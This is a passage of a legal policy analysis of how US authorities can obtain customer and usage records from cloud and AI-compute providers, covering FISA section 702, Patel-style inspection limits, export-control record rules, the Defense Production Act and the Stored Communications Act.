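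Under section 702, the government may target a non-U.S. person if it reasonably believes the target is outside the United States and expects to get foreign intelligence from them. The target can be a group or a company, and doesn't have to be a spy or a terrorist. A company incorporated in the United States generally counts as a U.S. person, so the government may target a foreign company abroad but not its American subsidiary.

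Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications describing the kinds of intelligence they want, along with procedures for choosing targets, limiting the use of information about Americans, and searching what they collect. The judges decide whether these comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but they don't approve the targets. The approved topics are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.

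The court can reject an application during its yearly review. In February 2025 it rejected the first application on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.

To follow the engineer's foreign handler, an NSA analyst starts with a "selector" the handler uses, such as an email address. The analyst writes down the facts showing that the handler is foreign, is abroad and is likely to communicate foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers later review the decision to target the handler, but no judge considers the handler's case. The NSA will also receive any emails between the handler and the engineer, but the government may not target the handler as a pretext for reading the engineer's mail.

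### What a provider must do

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the provider a directive. The provider must immediately supply the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and keep the work secret. An email company turns over communications to and from a specified address, and a telecommunications company may have to give access to the cables that carry internet traffic (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026).

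A provider can challenge a directive before the FISC. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the same court to compel it, and the judges can hold it in contempt. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on section 702, puts the fines at $250,000 a day or more. A provider that complies is protected from lawsuits. Providers have even less reason to resist a directive than an NSL, since the customers concerned are foreigners who will probably never find out.

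Once the government has the data, the FBI, CIA and NSA can search it for Americans' communications without a warrant. These searches are the most disputed part of the program. By its own count, the FBI made 119,383 of them in 2022 and far fewer after it tightened its rules. The recent figures may be too low. In a ruling the government has not published, the FISC criticized agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording these as searches, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

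The table gives ODNI's latest counts. The FBI's figures run from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers in those records | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |
| Individual surveillance and search orders | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Estimated targets of those individual orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |
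| Estimated section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI searches of section 702 data for U.S. persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The number of section 702 targets rose by 20 percent in 2025. The three business records orders that year produced an average of nearly 90,000 identifiers each. ODNI counts everyone who was in contact with a target, so a single order can still expose many people, even though Congress has banned bulk collection.

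### Why data centers were at issue in 2024

Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider." FISA defines that term more broadly than the Stored Communications Act (SCA) defines a similar one. Since 2008, FISA's definition has covered telephone companies, email services and remote computing services, which clearly include firms that rent storage or processing to the public. The 2008 definition also included any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage.

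A company can fall outside all of these categories if it only supplies space, electricity and cooling to tenants that provide the communication and cloud services. In 2022 the FISC ruled that an unnamed company did not meet the definition and did not have to obey a directive. The appeals panel agreed in 2023 and left it to Congress to change the law. The published opinions black out the company's line of business, but The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned data centers for cloud computing.

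Congress closed the gap in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The new definition adds any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. The provider no longer has to offer a communication service or have access to the communications themselves. Congress excluded businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

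Critics, led by Senator Ron Wyden and the Brennan Center, objected that nearly every business has access to a router or a server. On a literal reading, the definition covers an office landlord, a computer repair shop and the company that maintains a building's wiring. Many of these businesses could not pick out one foreigner's messages, so the critics feared that the NSA would demand access to the equipment, which carries everyone's traffic, and be left to limit its own collection to what it was allowed to take.

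The Justice Department promised in a letter to the Senate that it would use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case, and would report to Congress on how it applied the definition. The promise probably reflected what officials wanted at the time, since a directive to a repair shop would be a clumsy way to collect email. But the promise doesn't bind a later administration, and the public can't check whether the government has kept it because the type of provider is classified.

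Congress could have named data centers in the statute, but officials wanted to avoid confirming what the court had kept secret, even though the press had already reported it. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the wording needed work and promised to narrow it later. ODNI's April 2026 report still quotes the 2024 text.

### The 2026 lapse

The 2024 Act renewed section 702 only until April 20, 2026. That April, Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension, so Congress passed a short one to April 30. On April 29 the House approved a three-year renewal with new limits on FBI searches. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that conservative members had added a ban on a government digital currency to the bill, and that the Senate would not accept the ban. The Senate sent back a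 second short extension, to June 12, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111.

Democratic support collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead ODNI. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's three-year bill. A last proposal, H.R. 9238, would have extended the law to July 2, but it also failed. All of FISA's Title VII, which contains section 702 and its definition of a provider, lapsed on June 12.

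Collection has continued. The court reportedly approved a new set of certifications in March 2026, and the law allows surveillance under an existing approval until that approval expires, on March 17, 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

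Companies would have a weak case for refusing to comply with existing directives after Section 702's repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that these directives remain binding, that the FISC can still enforce them, and that companies keep their protection from lawsuits. When an earlier version of the law expired in 2008, the court ruled that a company still had to obey a directive it had received before then.

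The 2024 definition is therefore no longer part of permanent law, but it still applies to orders, authorizations and directives that were in effect on June 12. It is less clear whether a data center would have to comply with a first directive issued now. The government could argue that the March approval is still in effect and allows new directives. The data center could reply that Congress preserved only directives that already existed.

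Congress had not renewed section 702 by early December. The government wants it renewed before the new Congress meets in January, and supporters hope to attach a renewal to the yearly defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on November 18 it was still undecided whether the bill's negotiators would include it. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill to renew section 702 and want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

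That requirement would not change what providers hand over. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would change this by repealing the 2024 definition and putting demands for technical assistance under the court's supervision. A House bill, H.R. 8035, would renew section 702 unchanged.

If Congress does nothing, from March 2027 the government will generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target whose communications it collects in the United States. It obtained such orders for about 606 targets in 2025, so it could not obtain them for all of the nearly 350,000 section 702 targets. Many of those targets would not qualify anyway, because a person can have useful intelligence without being a foreign agent.

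### Customer and usage records

Section 702 mainly yields communications, but also some records about them. ODNI reports that in 2025 the NSA ran 8,328 searches for Americans in its non-content section 702 data, such as records of who contacted whom and when. Apple lists subscriber information and connection records among the things a FISA order may require, but the list covers FISA orders in general, so it doesn't show what Apple has supplied under section 702.

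It is less clear whether the government can use a directive to demand a provider's own billing and usage logs. The statute allows the government to acquire "foreign intelligence information" from a provider, and a log of what a foreign ministry runs on rented servers could qualify. But the procedures the court approves are built around selectors such as telephone numbers and email addresses, which are better suited to collecting messages than billing and usage records. Because the government's demands are secret, it may have settled the question in practice without outsiders knowing.

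Even on the government's broadest reading, it would have to start with a particular foreign target abroad whose activities fall within one of the four approved topics. It could ask a cloud firm about an account used by a foreign weapons laboratory, but it could not ask for a list of all the firm's customers, or of the ten foreign customers who used the most processing time, because it would not yet have a target. It could not target an American customer at all.

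FISA's pen register power is better suited to customer records. It lets the government record the numbers and addresses that a target's phone or account contacts, and the court can also order the provider to disclose the customer's name, session times and means of payment. If the target is not a U.S. person, the government can use this power in any foreign intelligence investigation. The government obtained one such order in 2025. But like the NSL statute for communication companies, this provision names only communication services, so a firm that just rents out processors could argue it is not covered.

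## Can a record-keeping rule let officials inspect records on demand?

Subpoenas, national security letters and foreign intelligence orders generally obtain only the records a firm has chosen to keep. Under a record-keeping rule, Congress, a city or an agency requires every firm in a trade to record certain information and keep it for a set time, even if no one suspects the firm of wrongdoing.

When a rule requires a firm to keep a record, an inspector who asks for it knows that it should exist, and a firm that doesn't have it has already broken the rule. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a fruit wholesaler could not use the right against self-incrimination to withhold his sales records, because wartime price controls had required him to keep them. Corporations don't have that right for any of their records.

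The duty to keep records is hard to challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep copies of customers' checks, because keeping a copy discloses nothing to the government. But the power to make a firm keep records does not automatically give officials the right to read them. The Court considered that right in a dispute over motel registers.

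### The Los Angeles hotel registers

Los Angeles made hotels record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, the make, model and license plate of any car parked there, the dates of the stay, the room, the price and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, came without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. The hotel had to keep the register at or next to the front desk for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

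A group of motel operators sued in 2003, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The operators were defending their own rights rather than their guests', and they could object because the registers were their own business records. Under *Miller*, a guest who gave a name at the front desk would struggle to object when the hotel passed it on.

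Justice Sonia Sotomayor assumed that the inspections were meant to make sure hotels kept their registers, which deters criminals from using the rooms, rather than to solve crimes. Officials don't need a warrant or probable cause for such an inspection, but they must allow precompliance review, a chance for the firm to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Los Angeles allowed no such review, and police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, its owner could refuse the next search only by risking arrest.

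The Court's suggested remedy would place little burden on the police. Suppose an officer comes to a motel for the fourth time in a week, and the owner believes the officer is trying to scare guests away. The officer can fill in a short administrative subpoena at the front desk without probable cause. Most owners would then hand over the register, but this one asks an administrative law judge to quash the subpoena and faces no penalty while waiting for a ruling. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register, the officer may guard it until the hearing. Police who want to arrive unannounced can get a warrant without telling the owner.

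The owner may well lose, since the *Morton Salt* test requires little more than that the demand be relevant and reasonably definite. The Court expected few owners to object, but it thought the possibility of review would still discourage officers from using inspections to harass people.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the ordinance because he considered hotels a closely regulated business. He also thought subpoenas, warrants and guards would be unworkable in a city with about 2,000 hotels. Justice Samuel Alito argued in a separate dissent that the Court should not strike down the whole provision when police could apply it lawfully in some cases, such as emergencies. Sotomayor answered that police may inspect the register in an emergency even without the ordinance.

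The city's best practical argument was that a hotel with time to object has time to falsify its records. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) explains that the ordinance was also meant to deter crime by letting hotels know that police could check at any moment. The Court replied that any agency with a record-keeping rule could make the same argument about falsified records, and that an officer could guard the register. Posting a guard works less well for a database that an employee can edit remotely than for a book on a front desk, so officials would need something like a preservation letter for the database.

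The majority decided only how police could inspect a hotel's register and left the duty to keep one in place. But its reasoning applies well beyond hotels. A commentator on SCOTUSblog predicted that governments would have to re-examine many of their inspection programs.

### Junkyards, mines and other closely regulated businesses

In some industries, officials can inspect without a warrant and without precompliance review. The theory is that anyone who enters such a business knows the government watches it closely, and so can't reasonably expect to keep inspectors out. By 2015 the Supreme Court had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

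The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), began when police entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his "police book", a list of the vehicles and parts in stock. State law required both, and he had neither. The officers then checked identification numbers around the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of this kind. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. The inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The inspection program must also be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which includes limiting inspectors' discretion.

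In *Patel*, the majority said the Los Angeles ordinance would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated. It found no need for police to inspect records without precompliance review, and the ordinance did not limit which hotels they could inspect or how often. The mining law the Court had upheld, by contrast, required inspections of underground mines at least four times a year.

### Could computing services count as closely regulated?

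No court seems to have ruled on whether a firm that rents out computing power belongs in the category. On present law it probably doesn't. A company doesn't need a federal license to open a cloud service, and most of the laws it must follow, such as those on taxes and consumer protection, also apply to many other businesses. Hotels in Los Angeles had to hold licenses, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, and the Court still found that they were regulated much like everybody else. Citing a brief from Google, it warned that under the city's approach it would be hard to imagine a business that didn't qualify.

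The government could argue that computing is more dangerous than lodging. The Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", whereas criminals can rent servers to attack hospitals, and somebody might train a dangerous AI model on rented chips. But most cloud customers, like most hotel guests, do nothing of the kind. Junkyards are a better precedent for the government, because their danger also comes mainly from what some customers bring in. However, the Court described junkyards as the major market for stolen vehicles and parts, and ordinary cloud computing is not mainly a market for crime.

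The government also gets little support from history. In *Burger* the Court treated junkyards as a new branch of the old trade in secondhand goods, so a lawyer might describe data centers as a new branch of the telephone industry. Regulators have supervised telephone companies for a century, but mostly their prices and service. In *Patel* the Court rejected a similar argument about inns, because the old laws that made innkeepers lodge travelers did not let officials search the inns.

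Congress could strengthen the argument for inspecting records on demand by licensing the largest AI data centers and scheduling regular inspections, since their operators would then know what they were agreeing to. Licensing alone might not be enough. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the medical profession as a whole is not closely regulated, although every doctor needs a license. The court therefore found that Texas regulators had violated the Fourth Amendment by demanding immediate access to patient records at a doctor's office.

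An agency that writes a record-keeping rule for computing firms has little reason to risk relying on the exception. Requiring a subpoena and giving firms a chance to object would slow the agency somewhat in the rare contested case, but it would remove the agency's largest constitutional problem.

### When the government wants everything, every month

New York City tried to avoid inspections by making firms deliver their records. A 2010 state law bans most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home, and the city wanted to find hosts who were breaking it. A 2018 ordinance required Airbnb, HomeAway and similar platforms to report every short-term rental listing to an enforcement office each month, whether or not the city suspected the host. The reports had to include the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of days rented, the platform's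 fees and details of the account that received the rent.

A platform that left out a listing faced a penalty of up to $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater. At a hearing, the judge used the city's first interpretation of this clause to calculate that Airbnb would have owed more than $1 billion in penalties for ignoring the law in 2016.

On January 3, 2019, a month before the ordinance was to take effect, Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked it in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y* (2019). He held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the platforms had their own reasons to keep the data private. Rivals could exploit it, and customers might leave a platform that disclosed it. Courthouse News reported that the ordinance would have made Airbnb produce a "wholesale replica" of its database on more than 700,000 bookings in 2016, apart from photos and videos.

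Engelmayer found the ordinance "devoid of any tailoring." He compared it to a law requiring the city to send every platform the same subpoena every month, forever, in a passage that the SDNY Blog reprints. EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019) quotes his view that such a demand on a whole industry would have been "unthinkable" before electronic storage.

He also applied *Patel*. The city argued that the lawsuit itself gave platforms any precompliance review they were entitled to. But the ordinance gave them no neutral forum in which to argue, before each monthly deadline, that the demand was unreasonable, according to Van Voris (2019), in *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data*. The city could still send targeted subpoenas about particular hosts.

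The platforms also argued that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) overrode the ordinance, but Data Protection Report (2019) noted that this argument did not justify an injunction. The city had tried to use the SCA's consent exception by requiring platforms to tell hosts that anyone who kept using the service agreed to the disclosure. Even if that consent is valid under the SCA, it can't waive the platforms' own Fourth Amendment rights.

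This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties settled in 2020. It doesn't make every reporting duty unconstitutional. In *California Bankers*, the Supreme Court also upheld the rules that make banks report large cash transactions. Those rules cover only transactions large enough to give the government some reason for interest. New York's ordinance had no comparable limit and covered lawful and unlawful listings alike.

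### How the export control rules do it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has a system close to the one the Supreme Court recommended. Its record-keeping rules, in Part 762 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover exports from the United States, later transfers between foreign countries, and other transactions subject to the export rules. Firms must keep contracts, invoices, correspondence, notes, financial records and other documents about these transactions, even when the transaction did not need an export license.

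A company must usually keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including any onward shipment it knows about. Suppose a company in Texas ships AI servers to a buyer in Malaysia in March 2024. It would normally have to keep the file until March 2029. If the buyer sends the servers on to China in May 2026 and the company learns of it, the company must keep the file until May 2031. Once BIS or another agency has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years have passed. A preservation letter under the SCA has a similar effect but lasts 180 days at most.

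Section 762.7, which covers access, treats firms in the United States and firms abroad differently. Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records*, officials may ask the Texas company to show them the required records and let them make copies, free of charge. BIS encourages firms to cooperate voluntarily. If the company doesn't, BIS's Office of Export Enforcement or the BIS office that enforces rules against joining foreign boycotts can issue a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the Commerce Department can ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena.

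The subpoena power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4820. The act lets the Secretary of Commerce obtain books and records from anyone subject to it, and lets a court order compliance after notice and a hearing. The hearing lets a company put its objections to a judge before it risks contempt for disobeying the order. The Los Angeles motel owners lacked this kind of review.

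In its initial request, BIS may ask to inspect only the records that the rules require the firm to keep. A subpoena can also demand "books, records, and other writings" beyond those, as long as they are relevant to an export investigation. If the Texas company had kept a private spreadsheet ranking its customers by how suspicious they seemed, BIS might need a subpoena to see it.

A firm in Malaysia that must keep records under the same rules has fewer options. Section 762.7 requires that it "shall produce" them on request, and mentions neither voluntary cooperation nor a court. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad, so such a firm probably can't rely on *Patel*. But an American court has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the United States. BIS's main leverage is that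 it can restrict what American exporters may send to a foreign firm whose use of the goods it can't verify, which gives a company that depends on American chips good reason to comply.

The system applies only when the export rules cover a transaction. The Texas company must keep its records of who bought the servers, but Part 762 doesn't generally require a firm to log what its customers compute.

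### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the president secure goods and services for national defense. Section 705 combines nearly every power discussed so far. The president may require any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," to keep records, file reports, give sworn testimony or allow an inspection of premises and books. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

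The section has some limits. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before starting it, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Officials must generally keep information confidential if the firm asks them to or the president considers it confidential, but the president can release it after finding that secrecy would harm the national defense.

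If a firm refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a district court to enforce it. Willfully failing to do what the section requires is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A firm that receives a demand for a report instead of a subpoena could therefore be penalized without an obvious way to object first. It could argue that *Patel* entitles it to a chance to object before any penalty. The government might answer that a firm contesting a demand in good faith doesn't act willfully, much as the Supreme Court interpreted the tax penalties in *Reisman*.

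President Joe Biden relied on the act in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report their plans to train the most powerful models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. These requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The requirements did not cover the cluster's customer records, and a plan to make cloud firms identify their foreign customers relied on a different statute. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

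Critics said that the order stretched a law about military supplies to regulate commercial software. They argued that reports on a chatbot's safety tests have nothing to do with whether the country can make enough of what its armed forces need. They also objected that the power to gather information exists to serve the rest of the act, which the government was not using to buy or ration AI.

The broad wording of section 705 arguably covers some of the order's reporting demands. A survey of who can train advanced models, and on what hardware, looks like the kind of industry study that Congress approved in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also notes that presidents may need extensive information from private industry to use the act well. A permanent duty to hand over test results is harder to defend as a study because it resembles supervision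 of the product. No court decided the question. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended its reporting demands but left section 705 in place for a later president to use.

The power is in force now but may soon lapse. Most of the act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. In September 2026, Congress moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported that Congress still had to decide what to do about government funding and other programs that expire the same day.

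A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 30, 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would raise the maximum fine for ignoring a demand to $100,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also put limits on using section 705 to obtain sensitive information that identifies individuals. Those limits could protect a list of people who rent servers, but probably not a list of companies that do.

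If Congress misses the deadline, section 705 may not expire at once. Under its own terms, the power lasts while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." But the act's expiry clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, ends everything in that part of the act except three listed sections, and section 705 is not one of them. The two provisions can be reconciled if the extra two years are for pursuing violations that happened before the act expired. The neighboring section lets the government keep suing and prosecuting over those violations, and the government might need access to records to do so. On that reading, officials could still investigate a defense contractor's old violations after December 11, but would have a weak basis for starting a new survey of AI companies.

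## Which instruments would govern requests for compute customer and usage records?

Congress has not written a statute about the records of compute providers, the firms that rent out processing power. An official who wants to know who is renting AI chips, or how many chips they are renting, must use an instrument that Congress designed for email, telephone calls, exports or business records in general. Which one works depends largely on whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers the provider and which of the Act's tiers the record belongs to.

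### Is renting out AI chips a remote computing service?

A firm that rents computing power to the public is probably a remote computing service (RCS) under the Stored Communications Act. A customer who sends code and data to a data center, runs a job on rented chips and downloads the result is doing much the same thing as a time-sharing customer in 1986. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, point out that the department's definition of cloud infrastructure closely matches the Act's definition of an RCS. CDT is a little more cautious and thinks cloud infrastructure firms will "usually" be RCS providers. No court appears to have ruled on whether a firm that rents out AI chips is an RCS.

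The data centers used to train the largest models are harder to classify. A developer that leases an entire data center to one AI company under a negotiated contract may fall outside the Act's protections because, like UOP's email system, the data center does not serve the public. A colocation center, whose tenants bring their own servers, may not provide processing at all. An AI company that trains on its own chips has no customer for the Act to protect.

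When the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover a provider, an ordinary subpoena can compel it to hand over all of its customer and usage records, and it may also hand them over voluntarily. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon from a covered provider may therefore have more statutory protection than a company that leases 50,000 chips from a provider that isn't covered.

### The records, one by one

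Suppose an Ohio firm rents H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to anyone with a payment card. If the firm is a remote computing service (RCS), its records probably divide as follows.

| Record | What the government probably needs | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, telephone and account number | Subpoena | Little is in doubt |
| Who owns or controls the customer | Section 2703(d) order | Whether an owner is part of the customer's "identity" |
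| Card, bank account or digital wallet | Subpoena | Little is in doubt |
| Amount of each invoice | Section 2703(d) order | Whether "means and source of payment" includes amounts |
| Login times and IP addresses | Subpoena | Whether a long series of addresses needs an order |
| Type of chip, number rented and dates | Subpoena, arguably | Whether these are "types of service" and session times |
| Hourly usage and job logs | Section 2703(d) order | When a job's name or settings become content |
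| Training data, code and model weights | Warrant | Whether the Act's older text, which allows less, is unconstitutional for such files |

Ownership is very important in export and spying cases, where the name on the account may belong to a shell company. The Act lists the customer's name among the records available by subpoena but doesn't mention the customer's owners. Officials can often identify them through company registries or a bank.

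A 2024 proposal would have required providers to report login addresses. CDT thinks obtaining these addresses may require a court order, although the Justice Department classes them as records that can be obtained with a subpoena.

A regulator would most want records of the type of chip and the hours rented, but these are the records on which the Act's wording is least clear. The subpoena list includes "types of service utilized" and session times and durations. A prosecutor could argue that renting 512 H100s is a type of service and that the rental period is a session. The provider could reply that Congress was thinking of a telephone plan or a dial-up connection, and that the number of chips describes how much of a service someone used. The prosecutor's reading seems reasonable for a line such as "512 H100s, March 3 to June 1." It is much less convincing for a minute-by-minute log of each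 chip's utilization, which looks like the transactional records Congress moved to a higher tier in 1994.

Job logs can also reveal content. A log entry showing that a job used 64 chips for nine hours is a usage record. But if the customer named the job "fine-tune on patient notes," the name reveals part of what the customer is doing, like the subject line of an email. A careful provider would remove such names before answering a section 2703(d) order.

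Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The provider's machines compute the weights, so the customer may never have uploaded them. But the Stored Communications Act's provisions on remote computing services also cover material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sends, so the weights probably have the same protection as the training data.

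A warrant doesn't guarantee that the government can read either. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys. All three also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data even while a chip is processing it, so the provider's staff cannot see it. The provider would still know who rented the machines and for how long. According to Lu, there is no public indication that these companies look into the details of the models their customers train.

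### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud infrastructure firms keep records about foreign customers and report some of those customers. Firms would have had to find out whether each new customer was foreign and, if so, verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. They would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details, and the IP address and time of every login. They would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign resellers of American services would have had to run similar checks.

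The reporting duty would have required providers to file a report within 15 days of learning of a foreign person's transaction that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, contact and payment details, and information about the training run.

Salgado and Litt argue that the SCA's ban on volunteering customer records to the government forbids an RCS provider from making such a report. A regulation would not lift the ban, because it is not legal process such as a subpoena. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Under ordinary rules for interpreting statutes, that act's general language does not override the SCA, which is more specific and was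 passed later, in 1986. Congress could have added an exception for declared emergencies to the SCA but did not.

CDT makes the same objection but finds no conflict between the SCA and the duty to keep records, because the Act restricts what a provider discloses, not what it retains. Officials could later obtain the retained records with the process each tier requires. CDT objects to retention on practical grounds. It argues that few documents prove US citizenship or permanent residence, so many firms would store copies of passports, which would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to stop.

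Commerce did not mention the SCA in its proposal. Its best reply would probably be that customers consent to the reports. A provider could require each foreign customer to agree to them when opening an account, and a customer who objected could rent elsewhere. CDT states that the consent exception doesn't apply but doesn't discuss consent given through a provider's terms. New York City tried this approach with Airbnb's hosts, but no ruling settled whether consent demanded by the government satisfies the SCA. Commerce could also point out that the 1977 act expressly lets the president require reports about the transactions it covers. That argument is weaker because the SCA lists the ways the government may compel disclosure of customer records, and a standing duty to report is not among them.

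Commerce could have met the objection without giving up the whole proposal. It could have limited the reporting duty to firms outside the SCA, as CDT suggested, or kept the record-keeping duty and used subpoenas to get records on particular customers.

The proposal also asked providers to judge whether a model could help with malicious activity, which included generating misinformation. CDT thought almost any large model would qualify. Lu notes that Commerce did not specify how to determine a model's capabilities.

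Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, and neither the AI reporting duty nor the customer identification duty currently binds anyone. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order removed the basis for the reporting duty. The customer identification plan also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place, so Commerce could revive the plan without a new order.

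### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used controls on chips to restrict who can be a compute customer. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. An interim final rule, published and effective on November 19, 2026, restricts this practice. It requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

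Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation (National Law Review, 2026). An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion of these operations per second at 8-bit precision, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so crossing it takes access to at least 758 H100s, or to five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, each with 72 newer chips.

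This is a low threshold for AI training. Even at their full rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the 2023 executive order required reports. TPP measures speed, so the rule concerns how much capacity a customer can use at once, not how much computing it does over a year. The rule counts capacity across data centers that share workloads, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting one large customer between two buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add separate customers' capacity together. Two Chinese-owned firms with 400 H100s each would be under the threshold individually but over it combined.

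#### What suppliers must document

To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, a chip supplier must now obtain enough information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need a license, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

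The checks may have to extend to customers' own clients. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction also covers a data center whose customer is, for example, a Singaporean company that trains AI models for a Chinese one. The data center can't learn this from its own billing system, so it would have to ask the customer.

The rule's monthly reports cover chip shipments, not how the chips are used. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, but a recipient with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is exempt if the supplier reports each transaction. Another National Law Review (2026) article lists the contents of the report as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business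 day of the following month. BIS can learn from the report that an American cloud company received 4,000 chips in Malaysia in December, but not who rented them in January.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

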